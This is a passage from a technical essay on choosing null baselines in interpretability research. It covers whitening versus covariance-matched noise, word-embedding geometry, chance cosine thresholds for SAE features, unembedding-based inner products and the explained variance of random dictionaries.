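A researcher can control for covariance by comparing raw activations with covariance-matched noise, or by whitening the activations and comparing them with white noise. The two tests are identical for one class of statistics.

A statistic T is affine-invariant if replacing every data point x with Ax + b leaves its value unchanged, for any invertible matrix A and any vector b. Let x₁, …, x_N be the data, and assume that Σ is invertible. Whitening gives

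yᵢ = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (xᵢ − μ)

and the covariance-matched null turns white noise ε₁, …, ε_N into

zᵢ = μ + E D^(1/2) εᵢ.

Both are invertible affine maps, so

T(x₁, …, x_N) = T(y₁, …, y_N)

T(z₁, …, z_N) = T(ε₁, …, ε_N).

The first line shows that raw and whitened data give the same observed value. The second shows that each draw of matched noise gives the same value as the white noise it was made from. The p-value and the excess over the null are therefore the same in both tests.

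Ebner and Henze (2020), in *Tests for multivariate normality*, show that an affine-invariant statistic has the same null distribution for every Gaussian, whatever its mean and covariance. They argue that any genuine test of normality should be affine-invariant, because otherwise rotating the data could change the result. According to *Testing for normality in any dimension based on a partial differential equation* (2019), a statistic is affine-invariant if and only if it depends only on the inner products yᵢ·yⱼ of the whitened data. Two examples are Mardia's skewness, which is the average of (yᵢ·yⱼ)³ over pairs of points, and the largest kurtosis along any direction.

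Isotropic noise is also an affine image of ε, so comparing raw data with isotropic noise gives the same result for affine-invariant statistics. The isotropic null is misleading only for statistics that are not affine-invariant, which include most of those used in interpretability. For these, the comparison shows only whether the data depart from isotropy in any way.

The four-point rectangle shows how whitening changes three common measures:

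- **Cosine similarity.** The points (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. After whitening they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.
- **Nearest neighbours.** The nearest neighbour of (3, 1) is (3, −1), at distance 2, while (−3, 1) is 6 away. After whitening, both are at distance 2.
- **SAE loss.** A reconstruction that gets only the horizontal coordinate right explains 90 percent of the variance before whitening and 50 percent after.

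In the third case, an SAE could absorb the whitening map into its encoder and decoder and keep the same latents. The loss would still change, because whitening turns the squared length of an error e into eᵀΣ⁻¹e. An error along an axis with eigenvalue λ then counts 1/λ times as much, so training on whitened data puts more weight on reconstructing the low-variance directions.

For measures like these, the two tests differ, and both are valid. Comparing raw data with matched noise shows whether the cosines, neighbours or losses are unusual for Gaussian data with the same covariance, while comparing whitened data with white noise shows whether they are unusual once every direction has equal variance. An SAE could beat the null in only one of the tests, for example if all the sparse structure lay in directions with little variance.

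One argument for whitening is that raw coordinates are arbitrary. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that a model could compute the same function after any invertible linear change of coordinates, which can change every cosine. But a transformer's normalisation layers rescale each vector by its length, which rotations preserve but linear maps in general do not, so raw lengths and angles are not entirely arbitrary.

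### Word embeddings against four nulls

Quigley applied the isotropic, permuted, covariance-matched and shuffled-text nulls to static word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word. The numbers therefore don't carry over to residual-stream activations in transformers, but the study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the null.

The main comparison used published GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings, both with 300 dimensions. Quigley sampled 2,000 words from each, spread evenly over ten frequency bands, and scaled every vector to length one. Each null had ten draws. The standardised excess is the observed value minus the null mean, divided by the null's standard deviation, and Quigley required it to be at least about 3 in absolute value.

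The main statistic was the Levina–Bickel estimate of local dimension. If points fill m dimensions evenly, the number within distance r of a given point grows as r^m, so in high dimensions most neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. With r_j the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at each point is

m̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹, summed over j from 1 to k − 1.

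Quigley used k = 20 and averaged over all points. The table also includes two measures based on nearest neighbours. Ollivier–Ricci curvature measures how much the neighbourhoods of adjacent points overlap, and the largest neighbour count shows whether the data have hubs, points that are close neighbours of many others. The last measure is the hyperbolicity ratio δ/diameter, which is zero for distances measured along a tree. Khrulkov and colleagues had taken low values as a sign that data suit tree-like, hyperbolic embeddings.

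| Statistic | GloVe | GloVe matched null | Word2Vec | Word2Vec matched null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel dimension | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| δ/diameter | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| Largest neighbour count | 257 | 195 | 113 | 83 |

The local dimensions of the two embeddings are 118 and 125 standard deviations below that of matched noise. The estimate of 26 would mean little without this null, because the method gives only 61 to 71 for noise that fills all 300 dimensions. Curvature is well above its null.

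The hyperbolicity ratio stays within two standard deviations of its null, so its low value is not evidence of a tree-like hierarchy. The largest neighbour count in GloVe is 184 standard deviations above isotropic noise but only 1.6 above matched noise. Against the isotropic null, every statistic passed the threshold for GloVe, and all but hyperbolicity passed for Word2Vec.

To find out where the low dimension came from, Quigley trained skip-gram (the Word2Vec method) and GloVe embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, and on three copies with the words shuffled within blocks of 100 million tokens. On the original text, skip-gram had a local dimension of 27.2 against 61.0 for its matched null, a deficit of 33.8. On the shuffled text, it had 71.1 against 75.6, a deficit of 4.5, or 13 percent of the original deficit. GloVe's local dimension was 21.6 below its null on the original text and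 4.0 above it on the shuffled text. Most of the deficit therefore depends on which words occur together.

Correlation dimension, which uses distances across much more of the cloud, was below its null by at least as much on shuffled text as on the original, so word frequency and the training procedure are enough to explain that deficit. Skip-gram kept 91 percent of its curvature excess on shuffled text, but its largest neighbour count rose from 74 to about 900, so a few hubs created the overlap that had been spread across the whole cloud. A statistic can therefore exceed its null by a similar amount in two data sets with quite different structure.

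Ten draws can't give a rank-based p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, although this hardly matters for a gap of over 100 standard deviations. Which words are sampled matters more for the smaller effects. A second sample of GloVe words moved the curvature by three null standard deviations, so Quigley treats results within about seven null standard deviations of zero as provisional. The retraining used one corpus and one original model per method.

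### Pitfalls in building the null

When the number of samples N is no larger than the dimension d, the sample covariance is singular and the whitening formula fails. With N = d + 1, the formula works, but the whitened points always form the corners of a regular simplex, so an affine-invariant statistic takes the same value on real activations as on noise. More samples fix this only gradually. *High-Dimensional Invariant Tests of Multivariate Normality Based on Radial Concentration* (2025) notes that conventional normality tests can lose power or give too many false positives as d/N grows. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, N should be many times larger than 4,096.

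**Sampling error in the null.** A matched draw has the data's covariance only on average. Its own sample covariance adds a second round of sampling error, so its eigenvalues are more unequal than the data's. The participation ratios are approximately related by

1/PR(draw) ≈ 1/PR(data) + 1/N.

For Quigley's skip-gram embeddings without length normalisation, the participation ratio is 127 and N is 2,000. The formula therefore predicts that the null falls short by 7.6, and the measured shortfall was 7.7.

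Theiler and Prichard (1996), in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, show that this kind of error can ruin a test. They tested whether data were Gaussian using the average fourth power, which depends on the variance as well as the shape of the distribution. The test should have rejected Gaussian data 5 percent of the time but almost never did. The variances of the draws were scattered around the variance of the data, so the data's average fourth power nearly always fell near the middle of the draws' values. When they used kurtosis, which doesn't depend on the variance, the test rejected the correct 5 percent.

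For other statistics, Theiler and Prichard rescale each draw to match the data's sample mean and variance exactly. For activations, this means whitening each noise draw with its own sample covariance, multiplying by E D^(1/2) and adding μ. With this correction, the average fourth power worked about as well as kurtosis. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) reports a similar advantage for several non-Gaussian nulls. Theiler and Prichard caution that exactly matched draws are suitable for hypothesis tests but not for putting error bars on an estimate.

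Independent noise vectors don't reproduce the similarity between tokens from the same passage. A statistic therefore varies less across null draws than it would across new samples of text, which makes differences between the real activations and the null look more significant than they are. Using one token per passage avoids this problem, and repeating the analysis on separate sets of passages measures how much the statistic varies across text.

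**Shrinkage.** When samples are scarce, a common remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces Σ with

(1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I

where I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. The result is invertible but closer to isotropic than the data, which brings back part of the problem that matching was meant to solve. Quigley tested this on Gaussian noise with unequal eigenvalues, using 50 to 200 points in 300 dimensions. Relative to the shrunken null, the noise had a curvature excess of 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations and a dimension deficit of 2.9 to 4.6. A threshold of 3 would often have found structure where there was none.

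If an analysis uses cosine similarity, the data and noise vectors should all have length one. The right order is to normalise the data, fit its mean and covariance, draw Gaussian noise with that mean and covariance, and then normalise the noise. Normalising the noise changes its covariance, so the match is only approximate, and the normalised Gaussian is no longer the maximum-entropy choice. Quigley recommends comparing the participation ratios of the data and the null as a check. They differed by 1.8 standard deviations for GloVe and 13 for Word2Vec, but in a direction that made Quigley's main findings harder to obtain.

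Normalising can also change the conclusion. Without it, GloVe's hyperbolicity ratio was 0.047 against 0.097 for the null, which suggests a tree-like hierarchy. Quigley's own Wikipedia embeddings fell below the null by a smaller amount, and the gap was slightly larger after training on shuffled text than on the original. Word frequency and vector length can therefore produce a low ratio without any hierarchy in the text.

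If a single direction holds most of the variance, nearly all random vectors from the covariance-matched null point close to that direction or its opposite. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions from this kind of null for three chat models and recorded the absolute cosine that 5 percent of pairs exceeded. It was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen, where one coordinate held 59 percent of the variance. Two feature directions in Qwen would need to be almost parallel to exceed that threshold.

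Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised Qwen's participation ratio from 1.0 to 39, so the null could discriminate again. But when Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a direction for refusing requests lay within a subspace for moral content, standardising and removing the dominant coordinates gave opposite results. With standardising, the refusal direction overlapped with the subspace more than the control directions did (0.20 against 0.10), but with the dominant coordinates removed, it overlapped less than the controls (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at a different token position or with a different prompt format, since changing the null can't settle the question.

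### Whether matching the covariance removes too much

The main objection to the covariance-matched null is that the model may have learned the covariance itself. Suppose a model represents the language of a text along one direction, which is also the first principal component. Matched noise has the same variance along that direction, so a test based on variance would find nothing unusual about a real feature.

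When Quigley retrained embeddings on shuffled text, the participation ratio rose from 127 to 256 for skip-gram and fell from 96 to 11 for GloVe. The covariance therefore depends heavily on which words occur together, and a null that matches the covariance already includes that part of what the embeddings learned.

There is also evidence that covariance can carry meaning in transformers. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as Gaussian clusters, each with its own covariance. Pushing an activation towards the centre of a cluster brought out a broad topic in the model's output, and pushing it along the cluster's main directions of variation often brought out a narrower concept within that topic. The matched null, however, uses a single Gaussian for all the data, so it does not reproduce the clusters or their local covariances. A suitable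 statistic could therefore still detect the clusters in real activations.

Failing to beat a matched null doesn't show that a feature is unreal, only that the test found nothing beyond the mean and covariance. Ebner and Henze make the general point that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it. Mardia's skewness, for instance, is zero for any distribution with the elliptical symmetry of a Gaussian, however heavy its tails.

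But the objection is not a reason to go back to isotropic noise for every claim. If a researcher claims that an SAE has found sparse components that principal component analysis would miss, the covariance is a rival explanation, and the null should include it. If the claim is that training shaped the covariance, matching it would remove the effect under study. The right comparison is then between the covariance of the trained model and that of a model trained on shuffled text or left with random weights. The null should keep everything that the claim does not attribute to the feature, as in these cases:

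| Claim | Null to beat |
|---|---|
| The activations are not white noise | Isotropic |
| Different coordinates depend on one another | Coordinate-permuted |
| The high-variance directions line up with particular features or weights | Rotated-spectrum |
| The data have structure beyond their mean and covariance | Covariance-matched, or white noise after whitening |
| The data have structure beyond their covariance and the distribution along each principal component | Permuted principal-component coordinates |
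| The order of the tokens matters | The same vectors in shuffled order |
| The pattern comes from which words occur together in the training text | Retraining on shuffled text |
| Training produced the pattern | Random-weights |

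## Testing feature directions by their angles and variance

Researchers often compare feature directions by cosine similarity. They treat a cosine near 1 as a sign that two SAEs have learned the same feature, and a cosine near 0 as a sign that two concepts are independent. Both kinds of result need to be compared with a null distribution, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and a large dictionary gives many chances of a close match.

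### Cosines between random directions

Suppose two directions come independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. We can rotate the space so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0), and the cosine is then the first coordinate of the second. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the cosine has mean zero and variance 1/d. Its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density:

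f(z) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)) · (1 − z²)^((d − 3)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function. That paper treats cosines more than three standard deviations from zero as significant, which works for a single pair that the researcher picked in advance. In 768 dimensions the threshold is 0.11, and about 65 of 24,576 random directions would exceed it in absolute value. Anyone who searches a whole dictionary for the closest match needs to know how good the best match would be by chance.

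The directions whose cosine with v is above t form a cap on the sphere around v. Among m random directions, the expected number inside the cap is

(m/2) · I(1 − t²; (d − 1)/2, 1/2)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistics libraries include. The typical best match is the value of t that makes this number equal to 1.

| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Best match for one direction among 24,576 | Best pair between two dictionaries of 24,576 |
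|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Dictionary size matters much less than dimension. In 768 dimensions, increasing the dictionary from 24,576 directions to 16 million raises the best match for one direction only from 0.14 to 0.19.

### Thresholds for matching features

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in using cosine similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 as reference thresholds for decoder directions. In 768 dimensions, a random pair has a chance below 10^(−30) of reaching 0.4. If the directions lay in the same 50 dimensions, any given direction would exceed 0.4 with more than 40 of 24,576 random directions, and about three of the 604 million pairs between two dictionaries of that size would exceed 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 therefore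 excludes nearly all chance matches unless the directions are concentrated in a few dozen dimensions.

Cosine similarity is much worse at finding related features. Droste and colleagues searched Pythia-160M for cases where a feature in the residual stream and a feature in the next layer's MLP output jointly produce a feature after that layer. They found 38,125 such combinations in which removing the MLP feature changed the resulting feature by at least two standard deviations. In 88 percent of these, both earlier features had cosines below 0.7 with the resulting feature, and in 62 percent both were below 0.4. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 54 and 19 percent, but they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

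A high cosine was still informative. Among Pythia combinations where the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the resulting feature, 70 percent passed the removal test, compared with 14.5 percent overall. A cosine above the null is evidence that two features write in similar directions, but a low cosine doesn't show that they are unrelated.

### Cosines between anisotropic vectors

Vectors from an anisotropic distribution have larger cosines. Let x and y be independent draws with mean zero and covariance Σ. The average of (x·y)² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the average squared length of each vector is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the lengths don't vary much, then

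average of cos² ≈ Σ λᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ)² = 1/PR

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. The typical cosine is therefore 1/√PR instead of 1/√d. For a power-law spectrum with α = 1 in 768 dimensions, PR is about 32, and the typical cosine rises from 0.036 to 0.18.

The participation ratio gives only the typical size of a chance cosine, whereas the largest one depends on the whole distribution. *Axis Tour* (2024) shows that cosines approach a normal distribution with variance 1/d if the coordinates are independent with equal variance and no single coordinate dominates the inner product. Massive activations violate the last condition, so a threshold in standard deviations then means little. It is safer to draw m vectors from the null distribution and record the largest cosine.

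Decoder directions need not follow the activation covariance, so it helps to measure the spectrum of the dictionary itself. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, did this for SAEs on all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions. They scaled every direction to length one, added up the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ, divided the sum by its average eigenvalue of 32 and subtracted the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of the result was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. The top axis of the dictionary therefore has 11 to 56 times the average eigenvalue, while a random dictionary of this size would reach only 1.38 times. (One sentence in the paper gives 10 to 55 as the range for the undivided matrix, but its largest eigenvalue can't be below 32.)

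At the most anisotropic layer, the top axis holds 7.3 percent of the dictionary's total squared length. Even if all the other axes were equal, the participation ratio would be at most about 155 and the typical cosine would be 0.08, more than twice the isotropic value. Such a share could arise if every direction had a cosine of 0.27 with a common axis. Two otherwise random directions would then have an average cosine of 0.07, and the best match among 24,576 would rise from 0.14 to about 0.20, still far below 0.7.

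The same spectrum can show which features are responsible. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from *Toy Models of Superposition*. For directions of length one, a direction's score is 1 divided by the sum of its squared cosines with every direction in the dictionary, including itself. A direction perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and a typical direction in a random dictionary of GPT-2's size scores about 1/33. A direction along the top axis of the most anisotropic GPT-2 dictionary would score about 1/1,800. Such crowding may come from the SAE as well as the model, for instance if the SAE learns many near-copies of one direction.

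### Pairing different tokens

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the contributions of adjacent layers to the same token had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. The paper's threshold for a correction was a cosine below −0.1, which is more than six standard deviations below zero for isotropic noise in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions.

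However, layer contributions are far from isotropic. In the layers with the most corrections, 500 to 800 principal components held 80 percent of the variance. Patrawala and colleagues therefore paired one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. This pairing keeps each layer's mean, covariance and non-Gaussian structure, and removes only the link between contributions to the same token.

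The cosines of these pairs had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about the standard deviation for isotropic vectors in 940 dimensions. The cutoff of −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean. If the tails are roughly Gaussian, a cosine below the cutoff occurs by chance in about one in 600 pairs, compared with one in 13 billion under the isotropic null.

The effect remains well above chance under the stricter null. Llama 3.1 8B has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, so chance would give about 0.05 corrections per token, but the token "sustainability" averaged 7.6 and the newline token averaged 12.4. Exceeding this null shows that the two contributions depend on each other, which is likely anyway because each layer's input includes the previous layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one by scaling the earlier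 contribution up and down, and the correction changed roughly in proportion.

### Variance along a direction

A feature direction can also stand out because the activations vary a lot along it. Over random directions v, the standard deviation of the variance vᵀΣv, as a fraction of its mean, is

√( 2 (d/PR − 1) / (d + 2) )

In white data, every direction has the same variance. In 768-dimensional data with a participation ratio of 160, the variance along random directions has a standard deviation equal to 10 percent of its mean, so a direction with twice the average variance is ten standard deviations above the mean.

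With GPT-2's PC1 share of 0.97, the fraction rises to 1.4, and the test mostly measures how close a direction is to the first principal component. A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 with that component has more than seven times the average variance. In such cases, the squared cosines (v·eᵢ)² across the principal axes are more informative than the direction's total variance. For random directions, these squared cosines have the same average on every axis.

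### Whitened cosines and the causal inner product

Whitening removes the effect of unequal variance on angles. For directions that a layer writes, the whitened cosine is

uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For directions that a layer reads along, Σ takes the place of Σ⁻¹.

Whitening can reveal when one high-variance direction has inflated a score. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures how well an embedding splits into a sum of one component per concept. In a two-dimensional example that doesn't split this way, the score was high only because one direction dominated the variance, and whitening lowered the score to 0.509.

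If the vectors are Gaussian with covariance Σ, whitening makes them isotropic, and the table of chance matches applies again. Decoder directions whitened by the activation covariance need not be isotropic. If they were random before whitening, they become slightly anisotropic. With activation eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/768, the participation ratio of the directions falls from 768 to 576.

Some researchers whiten with a different matrix. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector γ(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The logit of y, its score as the next token, is the inner product λ·γ(y), where λ is the final activation. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, we can replace

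γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀), and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

without changing a single prediction, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Each logit becomes λ·γ(y) − λ·γ₀, and the second term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

The predictions therefore don't determine the angles between directions. For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the idea that models represent concepts linearly as a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for when two representations are the same.

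Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use the meanings of concepts to define the angles between their directions. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts orthogonal. For unembedding vectors u and v, they estimate it as uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, which is the ordinary inner product after whitening the vocabulary's unembedding vectors.

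The map A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) whitens the unembedding vectors, so activations need the inverse map, Cov(γ)^(1/2). *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this map. The squared length of an activation difference δ is then δᵀ Cov(γ) δ. If we ignore the final normalisation layer, this is the variance across the vocabulary of the logit changes that δ would cause.

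The unembedding covariance comes from the model's weights and is large along directions that strongly affect the logits, while the activation covariance depends on the text and the layer and is large along directions in which the activations vary. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 97 percent of the activation variance on one axis. Acharya and colleagues reported that the top 409 axes of the same model's unembedding matrix hold only 27.5 percent of its variance.

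Orthogonality under the causal inner product is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' work appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

### Moving concepts between languages

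Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening with the unembedding covariance helps carry a concept from one language to another. They used four language pairs and 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their 27 concepts came from word pairs, such as a verb and its past tense or a country and its capital. They computed each concept's direction as the average difference between the final-layer activations for the two words in a pair.

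For each language, they averaged γγᵀ over the tokens in that language and added a small multiple of the identity matrix. Whitened alignment maps a concept direction v in the source language to

v̂ = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v

where Q is the rotation that best aligns the two whitened spaces. The score is the cosine between v̂ and the same concept's direction in the target language. The competing method is the best rotation without whitening.

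Over the 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat plain rotation 50.3 percent of the time. Acharya and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the rotated-spectrum null, which keeps the eigenvalues but randomizes the eigenvectors. The null version won 51.0 percent of the time, and a paired test found no difference between the two (p = 0.95).

They conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from shrinking the high-variance directions, whatever those directions represent. But whitening hardly helped, raising the average cosine by 0.0009 with the real eigenvectors and by 0.0010 with random ones. A task that whitening doesn't affect is a poor test of whether the eigenvectors are the right ones.

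The paper's method also doesn't quite match the causal inner product. It multiplies activation differences by Σ^(−1/2), whereas Park and colleagues' geometry requires Σ^(+1/2). But according to the paper's appendix, the concept vectors came from the unembedding matrix, in which case −1/2 would be the correct exponent.

Other directions do outperform a rotated-spectrum null. Franco and colleagues studied attention heads, which score a pair of tokens r and s as rᵀΩs for a learned matrix Ω. The singular value decomposition of Ω splits this score into a sum of terms σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s). If the singular vectors uₖ and vₖ match features, a few terms should account for most of the attention. In Pythia-160M, on a task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence, one to four terms were typically enough by the end of training. This concentration disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors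 at random and kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain the concentration. The test shows that the singular vectors align with some structure in the activations, but it doesn't identify the features involved.

### Concepts on low-variance axes

Acharya and colleagues also measured how each concept direction spreads over the eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix. Starting from the eigenvector with the highest variance, they plotted the cumulative share of the direction's squared length against the cumulative share of the variance. Their score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, which is negative if the direction lies mostly along low-variance eigenvectors. The score averaged −0.282 and was negative in all 17 models.

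Random directions also fall below the diagonal, with scores between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models. This happens because a random direction has only about a tenth of its squared length on the top tenth of the axes, which hold 26 to 40 percent of the variance in the eight models with published figures. Concepts in the Qwen models scored 0.05 to 0.21 lower than random directions, so the effect there is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest.

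A second measure is the share of variance covered when the curve reaches half of the concept's squared length. It averaged 0.93 for concepts and 0.76 for random directions. But in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and OLMoE-1B-7B, concepts scored no higher, or barely higher, than random directions.

Taking the difference between paired words cancels whatever they share, which could itself remove high-variance components. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that involve no subtraction. The first used the decoder directions of the five SAE latents whose activity differed most between the paired words. The second used the weights of linear probes trained to recognise each concept. On Gemma-2-9B, the probes did no better than guessing on 25 of the 27 concepts.

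| Model | Method | Score for concepts | Score for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE | −0.240 | not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAE | −0.276 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAE | −0.193 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | −0.167 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Probe | −0.185 | −0.175 |

The p-values for these scores are all below 10^(−13), but they appear to test for a difference from zero, which random directions would also show. In the one case with a published random score, the probe does only slightly better than random. Random directions score −0.186 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the unembedding spectrum of Llama-3.1-8B is about as uneven as that model's, so the SAE result for Llama-3.1-8B is probably close to chance too. In the paper's plots, nearly all concept curves do fall below the random band for the Gemma-2-2B SAE and the Llama-3.2-3B probe. Some effect may therefore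 remain, but the two checks support the main finding less strongly than the p-values suggest.

Acharya and colleagues used a better null baseline for concept directions taken from the unembedding vectors, comparing them with the differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. In four models, the concepts scored between +0.05 and +0.10, and the random pairs between −0.07 and −0.12. Concepts therefore lie towards the high-variance axes of the vocabulary, but in most models they lie towards the low-variance axes of the activations. The vocabulary result is partly expected, because a contrast that recurs across many words, such as present and past tense, adds variance along its own direction.

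### The steering test

Acharya and colleagues suggest that the high-variance axes carry syntax and that concepts on the other axes interfere with it less. To test this, they split each concept direction into its parts on the top and bottom tenths of the axes by variance. They added each part to the residual stream at four layers and measured how much perplexity increased on ten Wikipedia passages. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

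| Model | Steering strength | Increase from top axes | Increase from bottom axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

Only the first three of the five differences are statistically significant. The bottom axes did far more damage than the top ones at strength 20 in Qwen2.5-3B. Acharya and colleagues also chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the full results.

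The top axes cause more damage partly because of how they are defined. A push of a given length along a high-variance axis of the unembedding matrix changes the logits more, whatever that axis represents. A test that matched the two pushes by their effect on the logits would give better evidence about syntax.

A classifier for parts of speech gives more direct evidence, though the effect is small. It was more accurate on the top tenth of the axes than on the bottom tenth in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and less accurate in both Qwen 2.5 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy was 64.1 percent on the top axes, 62.5 percent on the bottom axes and 60.2 percent on random subspaces of the same size. With all dimensions it reached 83.3 percent, so the top axes lack much of the information about syntax.

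### Whitening by the activation covariance

None of these experiments tested whitening by the activation covariance. Acharya and colleagues used an uncentred matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and they note that activation covariances may differ in structure. A concept on a low-variance axis of the unembedding matrix has little direct effect on the logits, but the activations could vary strongly along that axis. Whitening the activations would then shrink that direction, whereas whitening with the unembedding matrix would magnify it.

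The rotated-spectrum test also applies to activation whitening, but a single dominant direction complicates the result. Whitening with the real eigenvectors shrinks that direction, while whitening with random eigenvectors mostly shrinks some other direction and leaves the dominant one in place. The real eigenvectors might therefore perform better just because removing massive activations helps. Comparing them with a third version that rescales only the first principal component would show whether the remaining eigenvectors contribute anything.

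## Testing a dictionary's scores against random dictionaries

Most published results about SAEs measure properties of the whole dictionary, such as how much variance it explains, how well a language model can describe its latents, and how useful the latents are for detecting or editing concepts. The natural null is a dictionary of random directions applied to the same real activations. It removes only what the SAE learned and keeps all the structure of the activations, so it can still score well because of that structure.

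### What a random dictionary explains

A short calculation, which does not come from any of the papers discussed here, predicts the explained variance of a random isotropic dictionary. Take one activation, subtract the mean, scale the result to length 1 and call it x. The dictionary has m random unit directions vᵢ, with cosines cᵢ = vᵢ·x. Choose the k directions with the largest cosines and add them up, weighting each by its cosine. Each chosen direction is cᵢx plus a part wᵢ perpendicular to x, so

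Σ cᵢvᵢ = A x + Σ cᵢwᵢ, where A = Σ cᵢ².

A is k times the mean squared cosine of the chosen directions. The parts wᵢ have lengths close to 1 and point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of the second term is also about A. If we multiply the whole sum by a constant s, the squared error is

(1 − sA)² + s²A

which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + A). The error is then 1/(1 + A), and the explained variance is A/(1 + A).

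In high dimensions the cosines are roughly Gaussian with variance 1/d. Write p for k/m, z for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ for the normal density. Then

A = (k/d) (1 + zφ(z)/p).

For d = 2,304, m = 73,728 and k = 160, z is 2.85 and the bracket is 9.97, which gives an A of 0.69 and an explained variance of 0.41.

| Dimensions d | Directions m | Active k | A | Explained variance |
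|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 80 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 320 | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| 2,304 | 16,000,000 | 160 | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 160 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The formula does not depend on the covariance of the activations, because a random isotropic dictionary has no preferred direction and so explains the same fraction of every activation. Gao and colleagues are also correct that an infinitely wide dictionary reconstructs anything, but that limit is far away, since making the dictionary over 200 times larger raises the explained variance only from 0.41 to 0.58.

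The estimate assumes that k is much smaller than d, that every token uses exactly k latents, and that the encoder projects activations onto the decoder directions. Refitting the k weights by least squares for each token would raise the value from 0.41 to about 0.43.

### Frozen decoders on real activations

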